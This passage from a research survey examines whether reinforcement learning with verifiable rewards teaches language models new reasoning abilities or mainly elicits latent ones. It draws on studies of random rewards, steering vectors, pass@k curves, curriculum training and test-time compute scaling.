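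But contamination can't be the whole explanation. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination, because an accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems when they trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, copies of the model saved during pretraining. The earliest checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains only after the start of mid-training, the late part of pretraining in which developers switch to selected, task-focused data.

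Mao and colleagues then trained two checkpoints, one from just before mid-training and one from just after it began, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which checkpoint had written the answers, and the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7. This difference must come from the models. But the gains varied enormously between runs, with one taking the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0% while many others gained little. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw no such effect in OLMo 2.

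In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Neither the reward nor the questions could have taught the model any mathematics here, so the ability it showed must have come from pretraining.

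All this makes Qwen a poor basis for general claims about RLVR. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains that don't reflect improved capability, and advise researchers to test new methods on several model families.

### Two words at the start

If training mostly makes an existing behaviour more common, triggering that behaviour directly should work about as well. Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026). For Olmo-3-7B, the best pair was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72%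 to 87%.

Longer answers don't explain why these openings worked, because some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored worse than no opening. Reinforcement learning also made the effective openings much more likely. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models mostly agreed on the next token when given the same preceding text.

Opening words such as "Okay" work because of the training data. In Olmo's mid-training data, "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and repeated part of the mid-training. When answers started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. In a similar experiment, they taught a model to respond to "Think duck duck goose" about as well as to "Think step by step".

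An ability that is latent in a recent base model when reinforcement learning begins may have been deliberately taught shortly before. Olmo could reason after two tokens partly because its developers had put long reasoning examples into the last part of pretraining. A base model from 2020 would probably not start reasoning after "Okay".

### Steering the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token. Adding a suitable fixed list, called a steering vector, to these activations can make a particular behaviour more likely.

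Venhoff and colleagues sorted the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal, according to the activations behind them. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards what the reasoning model would write. The base model then worked through new problems by itself, except where the two models preferred different next tokens. At those points, the reasoning model's activations determined which category's vector steered the base model.

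For four reasoning models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering the base model on only about 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model. With Qwen2.5-32B, the base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the steered model 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. On MATH-500 the scores were 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%. Choosing the steering category at random closed only 20–28% of the gap, and steering vectors with random directions made the model worse.

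Steering worked much less well for models that had learned by fine-tuning on R1's reasoning, closing 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use steps it already knows, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can teach new steps. They acknowledge that a weakness in their method could partly explain the low figure. Their conclusion is another reason not to treat improvement after fine-tuning on a small dataset as proof that a model already had the ability.

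A base model may contain a vector without being able to use it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) used a base model's activations to derive vectors for backtracking. Adding them made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Venhoff and colleagues' steered model needs the reasoning model at every step to determine where and how to intervene.

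### Replacing 4% of the tokens

These studies use different models and problems, so their percentages aren't comparable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several of the explanations on one pair of models, Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. For each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, they sampled 16 answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and they measured how much of that gain each change to the base model recovered.

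They began with power sampling, which favours answers that the base model itself considers likely. It picks a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=4$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so the method generates an answer in blocks and repeatedly proposes changes to them. If reinforcement learning only concentrated probability on answers the base model already favours, power sampling should come close to matching its results.

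On MATH-500, the method recovered 18–27% of the gain across three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely next token. More answers broke off without a result (22.4%, versus 12.2% for ordinary sampling), and more ended in repetition. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, but a longer token limit or different settings might help.

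Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the answer as usual, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models had different first choices for the next token. At those positions, they used the trained model's token. Both models then continued from the combined text.

| Change to the base model | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems | Share of the gain recovered |
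|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Power sampling, only where the two models probably differ | 9.8% | None |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | None |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's first choice wherever the two models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
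| Replace the base model with the trained one | 19.3% | 100% |

The 90.5% estimate has a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. The result also held for the three pairs on MATH-500, where replacement recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain.

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with it recovers about a third of the gain. That is far less than Wang, Dravid and colleagues found for their openings, but the models, token limits and reinforcement-learning runs all differ. The share also depends on the training used for comparison, because an opening accounts for a smaller share of a larger improvement.

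The trained model's most visible habit is writing "Wait", which it does about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But inserting "Wait" by rule, for instance where the base model would start a new heading after a formula, more than halved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. In these answers, about three-quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model changed ordinary words, and only about 2% were openings or pauses such as "Wait".

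One problem from AIME 2025 shows how a single token can matter. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy

$$12x^2-xy-6y^2=0.$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, giving two families of solutions with 67 and 51 pairs, which add up to 118. The base model's first choice here was to start a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". Next came the question of whether the families overlap, and the base model, writing most of the text itself, found that both contain $(0,0)$, so the correct total is 117. The base model alone never reached 117 in 16 attempts, while the combination reached it 10 times and the trained model 15 times.

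On another problem, the same kind of pause did not help. The answer had placed the diagonals of a rhombus on the coordinate axes. The text after "Wait" correctly raised the question of whether they had to lie there, but the answer kept the assumption and reached a wrong result.

### Why a few tokens can carry a lot

The 4% figure counts tokens, not the knowledge needed to choose them, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds only 4% to the model. If a grandmaster overrules a beginner's move twice in a game of 50 moves, only 4% of the moves change, but the beginner may well win. Choosing those two moves takes much more knowledge than the moves themselves contain.

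An average answer in the experiment contained about 250 tokens borrowed from the trained model. Even if each was just a choice between two equally likely continuations, together they would carry about 250 bits, enough to pick out one text from about $10^{75}$. Each choice also depends on the problem and everything written so far, and the borrowed tokens made the answers almost twice as long as the base model's. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure counts everything a program must contain to reach a score, so for this method it would include the difference between the trained model and the base model, not just the tokens the trained model supplied.

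Zhang and colleagues' other results show that choosing the right token is harder than finding where a change is needed. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training changed its predictions most. A classifier that used only information from the base model ranked such a position above an ordinary one up to 98% of the time. But at the positions where the two models differed, using the base model's first choice recovered far less of the gain than using the trained model's first choice.

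"Alright" is different, because anyone can write it at the start of every answer without consulting a trained model. Its 35% is therefore much better evidence of latent ability than the 90.5%. The larger figure is still informative, since the base model wrote the other 96% of the tokens and could carry out a check once prompted. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is probably not chance, though its lead over the base model could be. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful when combined with the base model's variety than the trained model's own results suggest.

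## Does reinforcement learning add abilities that the base model lacked?

Reinforcement learning can add abilities, but ordinary training on mathematics often seems mainly to make the base model's occasional successes more frequent. Researchers usually test this by giving the base and trained models many attempts at the same problems. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails hundreds or thousands of times, training has probably added an ability. On mathematics benchmarks, the base model often solves more problems than the trained one, given enough attempts. But on puzzles designed to control what the model had seen before, the trained model has sometimes solved far more.

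### The case for elicitation only

The best-known evidence that RLVR adds no new abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared four base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, with no solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

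The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Two models from stronger training runs led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but the base models still overtook them with more attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

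*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will usually solve only the first, so its pass@256 is about 51%.

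Yue and colleagues saw something like this in one of their own training runs. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. This was partly because the trained model's answers had become less varied. But when they made its sampling more random, to match the variety of the base model's answers, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$.

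A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so the researchers also read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. In this small sample, then, the base model could reach the answer through sound reasoning on most of the problems it rarely solved.

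Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning gave the opposite result. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions, and this model beat its base model at every value of $k$. This shows that pass@k can reveal an added ability when there is one.

A newer study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, points the same way but used a much easier test. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The problems were fairly easy for it, though, since it succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts and needed no more than eight attempts to solve 78% of them.

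Du and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and most of its early improvement was in formatting. Its score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be both correct and in the required format, but changed much less when format was ignored. Without training, the original model reached 19.2% on the stricter measure when they strengthened a few of its internal features, mostly ones connected with layout and separating steps. When they continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. But higher accuracy alone can't show whether the model had been unable to solve the extra problems before.

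### Partial credit and a long plateau

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that longer training changes the result. They found that their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these gains appeared on puzzles with two-dimensional patterns of letters, where the base model did poorly. Sun and colleagues also point out that such evidence usually comes from training on a large mixture of problems, which makes it hard to tell why a model improved.

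They therefore built a narrower test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for them, so no model could have seen the solutions. One family of puzzles asks for a program that accepts any tape containing a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none of them.

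Rewarding only fully correct programs achieved nothing, because GRPO has no signal to learn from when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues therefore started with partial credit, rewarding a program for the share of test cases it passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, but by then the model occasionally wrote a fully correct program. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

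Anyone who had stopped that run after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. The result is still consistent with the claim that an all-or-nothing reward fails on such problems, because partial credit gave the model information that it couldn't get from complete failures. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, even partial credit never led to a complete solution.

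Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were similar enough to the original ones. After practising on puzzles about matching repeated colour patterns, the model went on to master the original family. Practice on puzzles that treated the tape as a binary number didn't help much, even though they were about as difficult as the colour puzzles.

### Learning to combine steps

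Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further and controlled the pretraining too. They trained a small transformer from scratch on nothing but chains of rewriting steps in an artificial language. Each rule replaces a letter with a longer string, or the string with the letter. Suppose the rules allow "nd" to become "q", "iq" to become "s" and "qs" to become "a". Then the word "ndiq" shrinks to a single letter in three steps:

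1. ndiq → qiq
2. qiq → qs
3. qs → a

In post-training, the model got a long word and had to shrink it to a particular letter, writing at most 256 tokens. Its reward depended only on the format and the last letter, so invalid steps could also earn it. At the lowest level of difficulty, the ordinary step-by-step solution fits within the limit. Each higher level needs one more step than the level before it, so the model has to find a shorter route. The base model rarely did, even with many attempts at each of the 16 problems per level:

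| Difficulty | Steps too many for the limit | Solved in 64 attempts | Solved in 256 attempts | Solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its training had included only levels 1 to 3.

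Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could check how the trained model did this. It had learned valid shortcuts that pretraining had not contained. Some combined consecutive steps, like going from "qiq" straight to "a", and others carried out independent steps together, like going from "ndiq" straight to "qs". At first, the model's successes used mainly single rules. Combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single rules at about 12,500, and the model increasingly reused the ones it had already found.

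Training only on the model's own successful answers worked less well. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it wrote many more invalid shortcuts. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and the same invalid step appears in one success and one failure. Imitating the successes teaches the model to repeat that step. GRPO also trains on the failures, so the success makes the step more likely, the failure makes it less likely, and the two effects cancel out.

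Pretraining also determined whether the shortcuts could appear. When the pretraining data rarely contained several shrinking steps in a row, reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts. Adding more shrinking steps without making them consecutive did not help much.

The length limit weakens this experiment as evidence for new abilities. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of the hardest problems by applying one rule at a time, so these problems may have been hard only because of the limit. The model did clearly gain a more compact way to use rules it had already learned.

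Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They disguised the names of the logical operations and first fine-tuned the model to remove one operation at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the limit. It rarely solved circuits whose step-by-step solutions were too long, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. All of these solutions contained at least one valid shortcut.

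The shortcuts also carried over to a related case. Training had required the model to learn that $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y)$ equals $X$, where $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", so $Y \oplus Y$ is always false. The model also reduced $X \lor (Y \oplus Y)$ to $X$ in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required this. But in 11 chances it never reduced $(X \land Y) \lor X$ to $X$, which depends on a different idea. Qwen3-4B had very likely seen all these rules in ordinary notation during pretraining, so reinforcement learning may partly have connected knowledge the model already had to the disguised symbols.

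### A few solutions from a teacher

Curriculum training, which matches the problems to what the model can currently do, has produced gains on ordinary mathematics benchmarks too. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to find out which ones the model can rarely or never solve.
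2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, half of them just within its reach and half just beyond it.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that is hard for the model but still produces some successes.

They then compared the results with the original models and with ordinary RLVR. The table gives the average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | After ordinary RLVR | After curriculum training |
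|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, curriculum training raised scores by 9.8 points and ordinary RLVR lowered them by 0.5. But the effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely between models, with Qwen3-8B gaining 14 points and Llama losing 15. Ordinary RLVR evidently doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, even when measured at large $k$.

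After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had originally failed, counting each model separately. They also failed 38 that they had solved before. Some of the changes in both directions are due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so retesting the original models would also have turned some failures into successes.

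The gain is hard to interpret for two other reasons. The teacher's solutions could have supplied ideas that the models lacked, so the gain can't be credited entirely to reinforcement learning. Some of the original scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had already learned from R1's reasoning, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt. Formatting errors or a tight length limit may well have lowered that score, and curriculum training could then have raised it by correcting the formatting or shortening the answers. The results are good evidence that a little outside help can move a model past a point where ordinary RLVR often stalls, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so by itself.

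### How rare can a latent ability be?

Lucky guesses become a serious problem at large $k$. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Real guesses are less evenly spread, but one correct AIME answer among a thousand attempts is still weak evidence of ability unless somebody checks the reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked it for some problems. Their programming results are more reliable, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

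Repeated failure cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all $n$ independent attempts at a problem, its true success rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The rate could therefore still be as high as 2.3% after 128 failures, or 0.3% after 1,024. Pooling attempts across problems gives a tighter limit on the average success rate. Abdulsalam and colleagues' base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of its 32 hardest problems, which puts its average success rate on them below about one in 10,000.

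Suppose the model's true success rate on a problem is one in a million. A test with 1,024 attempts would then have only a 0.1% chance of finding a success, while a test with a million attempts would have a 63% chance. The model does sometimes produce the answer, so the ability could be called latent, but someone would still have to pick that answer out of about a million, which takes about 20 bits of information. If each of 100 problems needed its own 20 bits, selecting all the answers would take 2,000 bits, and those bits would not help with the next problem.

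If one short prompt instead raised the success rate on all 100 problems, and on new ones, the ability would be latent in a much more useful sense. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score. This measure captures the difference, but pass@k does not. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would produce a correct solution with an astronomical number of attempts, and they base their argument on 128 or 1,024 attempts having been enough.

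Some researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that RLVR can never take a model beyond its base model. Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise one such argument, by Fang Wu and colleagues, as the claim that training on a model's own answers cannot amplify an answer with zero probability. This is true but applies less often than it seems to, because a language model gives every possible token some probability. An answer has zero probability only if the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. In practice, the result depends on whether a correct answer turns up during training. If one answer in a million is correct, and answers are sampled in groups of 16, that would happen about once in 62,500 groups.

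The argument also leaves largely open how training changes the probability of an answer that the model never produces while training. A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding success on an easy problem can make the steps of a hard one more likely. This is probably how the model in the rewriting experiment came to solve levels 4 and 5. Its probability of solving them must have risen a lot, although it never earned a reward at either level.

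### Counting the information a model absorbs

Excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues proposed in January 2026, instead adds up how far the model's predictions during training fell short of the finished model's. The total is small if the model needs only a hint, for instance because it is mainly unsure what the task requires. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer is wanted, and the model doesn't have to learn any new arithmetic.

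The average per example makes the difference between eliciting and teaching easier to see. Imagine a task with four equally likely answers, so that an untrained guess costs 2 bits per example, and a finished model that needs only 0.1 bits:

| | Ability already present | Ability learned gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of successive examples | 2 bits, then 1, then 0.1 for all the rest | Falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.1 over 1,000 examples |
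| Excess after 100 examples | 2.8 bits, or 0.028 per example | 9.5 bits, or 0.095 per example |
| Excess after 1,000 examples | 2.8 bits, or 0.0028 per example | 950 bits, or 0.95 per example |

If the model already has the ability, the average falls as the training set grows, because later examples add nothing, but if the model has to learn the ability, the average can rise at first. Donoway and colleagues explain this rise with a task that needs several separate pieces of knowledge. If there are 20 pieces and each example contains one at random, the model needs about 72 examples on average to see them all, and until then it can't do the whole task reliably.

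They report both patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with several model families. When they shuffled the labels, the measure fell to nearly zero, as it should if the model learns nothing that applies to new examples. They could also turn teaching into eliciting by first teaching the model a skill such as multiplication, which reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100.

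The measure depends on the training method, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same. Learning a new answer format can also be mistaken for an ability the model already had, because it produces a large gain from the first few examples and little afterwards. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A more serious problem for this dispute is that their theory covers supervised fine-tuning and not reinforcement learning, where the model usually gets no correct solution to predict. A simpler count of bits still applies to reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and only about 0.00002 bits if the chance of success is one in a million. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, so its rewards for correct answers could have provided up to 5.3 million bits. That is far more than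 a hint, although the total doesn't show how much of that information the model absorbed.

### When training adds an ability

A good part of the disagreement disappears if a task consists of steps that the model can already do, but not reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives the example of a task with five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

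$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024,$$

or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.168,$$

or about once in six. Each step has become a little over twice as reliable, but the whole task has become about 70 times as likely to succeed. Someone looking at the steps would say that training sharpened an existing ability, and someone looking at the task would say that it created a new one.

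The paper tests this with invented algebra problems, such as one inspired by the rotors of an Enigma machine. Each letter stands for a number, starting with A as 0, and the model adds two groups of letters position by position, wrapping from Z back to A. For example, "A, C, Z" combined with "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". Training used only single operations, and the test required two to five in a row. Of the tasks the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the average success rate for this group was about 60%.

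The paper counts these as new abilities because it defines a model as incapable of a task if it fails all 128 attempts. That seems like too few attempts. A model with a true success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether it counted as capable of the task would depend mainly on how many times it was sampled. Raising the success rate from one in 400 to more than half is still a real practical change, because a model that succeeds once in 400 attempts is useless to most people.

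Problem difficulty explains much of the remaining disagreement. On GSM8K problems like those of Du and colleagues, the base model already succeeds often enough that training can do little except make it more consistent. On the hardest Manufactoria puzzles, it never succeeds, so training has no successes to reinforce. New abilities have appeared mostly between these extremes, on problems where the model very rarely finds a full solution but can earn a reward for a smaller success, such as a single operation, an easier version of the problem or a program that passes some of its tests.

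Longer training helps if the model has something to build on. The rewriting model needed thousands of rounds before its shortcuts became common, and the Manufactoria model needed hundreds of steps before it improved at all. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* got its results after 100 steps, because its models could train on each operation directly. But in the run that Yue and colleagues followed, more training reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. Longer training can concentrate a model on the solutions it already produces most often. Some models in the algebra experiment even got worse at single operations they had handled well before.

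The benefit of training also depends on how new problems differ from the training problems. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model was trained on separate skills, such as handling a moving container or gravity, and then solved 60–70% of new problems that combined some of these skills, up from almost none. But it still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. Similarly, in the logical circuits experiment, the model extended a shortcut to a closely related one but never found one based on a different idea. Both results come from models with 4 billion parameters and are weak evidence about what much larger models can learn from far longer training.

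## What does more computation at the time of use buy?

More inference compute can raise a model's score a lot without changing the model, but usually only if there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A user can put the extra compute into one longer attempt, in which the model keeps reasoning and corrects its mistakes, or into many separate attempts, with a choice among them at the end. In 2026, scores on some hard tasks are still rising after 10 million tokens, while scores on others stop rising before 16,000.

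### Picking one answer out of many

Majority voting, as in self-consistency, takes the most common final answer. Best-of-n keeps the attempt that a judge, usually a model trained to rate solutions, rates highest. Some tasks also have a reliable checker that accepts or rejects each attempt, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs or unit tests that compare a piece of code's output with the correct output.

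Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how much the results of repeated attempts depend on the method of choosing among them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming issues, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56% of the issues. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt per issue.

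"Large Language Monkeys" sampled thousands of answers to problems from MATH, which has no automatic checker. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when voting or a learned judge chose the final answer, the same hundredfold increase in attempts raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at most, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

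A small calculation shows why. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$. The share of accepted answers that are right is then about

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a batch of 250 attempts has a 92% chance of containing a right answer, and contains 2.5 of them on average. A random pick is right only 1% of the time, and voting fails if any wrong answer turns up more often than the right one. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers leaves about 25 of them alongside the 2.5 right ones, so a pick from the accepted answers is right about 9% of the time. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, the pick is right about 91% of the time. These percentages don't depend on the number of attempts, so beyond a certain point only a better checker helps.

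The 56% on SWE-bench Lite therefore overstates what a programmer would get. The benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts, and someone fixing a new bug would often have to write such tests first. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the issues had tests that could give different results for the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, tests for 35 of the 122 problems they examined rejected solutions listed as correct.

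Where good tests exist, several attempts with a cheap model can beat one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, whereas one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Brown and colleagues also found that pass@k often follows a fairly regular curve,

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

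where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures would predict about 65% for 1,000 attempts, so the next 750 attempts would add only about 9 points. Some of the gains at large $k$ are probably lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, got 57% of them right at least once in 10,000.

### One long attempt or many short ones?

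A model can build on its earlier answer by revising it, but it is more likely to try different approaches if it makes separate attempts. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on MATH, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned to revise its answers. The model did best on easy questions when all the computation went to revisions, and on hard questions when it started several times and revised each answer.

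Choosing the mixture based on each question's difficulty matched ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers instead of 256. But Snell and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers and left that compute out of the comparison, so the practical saving was smaller.

Revision can also make answers worse. The model changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Snell and colleagues therefore kept every version and used voting or a learned judge to choose among them. A single long attempt may also need a way to choose among the answers it produces.

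*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a good enough judge and search method, a model with one billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, though the best method depended heavily on the model, the judge and the difficulty of the problem. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single longer chain of reasoning used fewer tokens than majority voting for the same accuracy, but voting could reach it 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

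### From Hex to language models

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that models had a large "test-time compute overhang". He treated each token as a word of inner monologue and assumed a rate of about 100 a minute. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, which he equated with a few minutes of his own work. Millions of tokens would correspond to several months. To guess how much this 10,000-fold increase might help, he used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

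Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had trained about 200 small networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. A larger search takes more inference compute. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search, which means that 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute were worth one of training compute. Four orders of magnitude would then be worth

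$$\frac{4}{1.2}\approx 3.3,$$

or, as Aschenbrenner put it, perhaps three. He compared this very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The calculation extrapolates beyond the Hex data, in which Jones varied the search only from 1 to 512 positions, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so the exchange rate can't hold indefinitely. Hex is also unusually favourable, because a program can apply the rules without error and recognise a win with certainty. A language model working on a research problem usually can't do either. Jones's networks had also trained with a search of 64 positions, while GPT-4 had little training in long reasoning. Aschenbrenner recognised this last difference and thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might overcome it.

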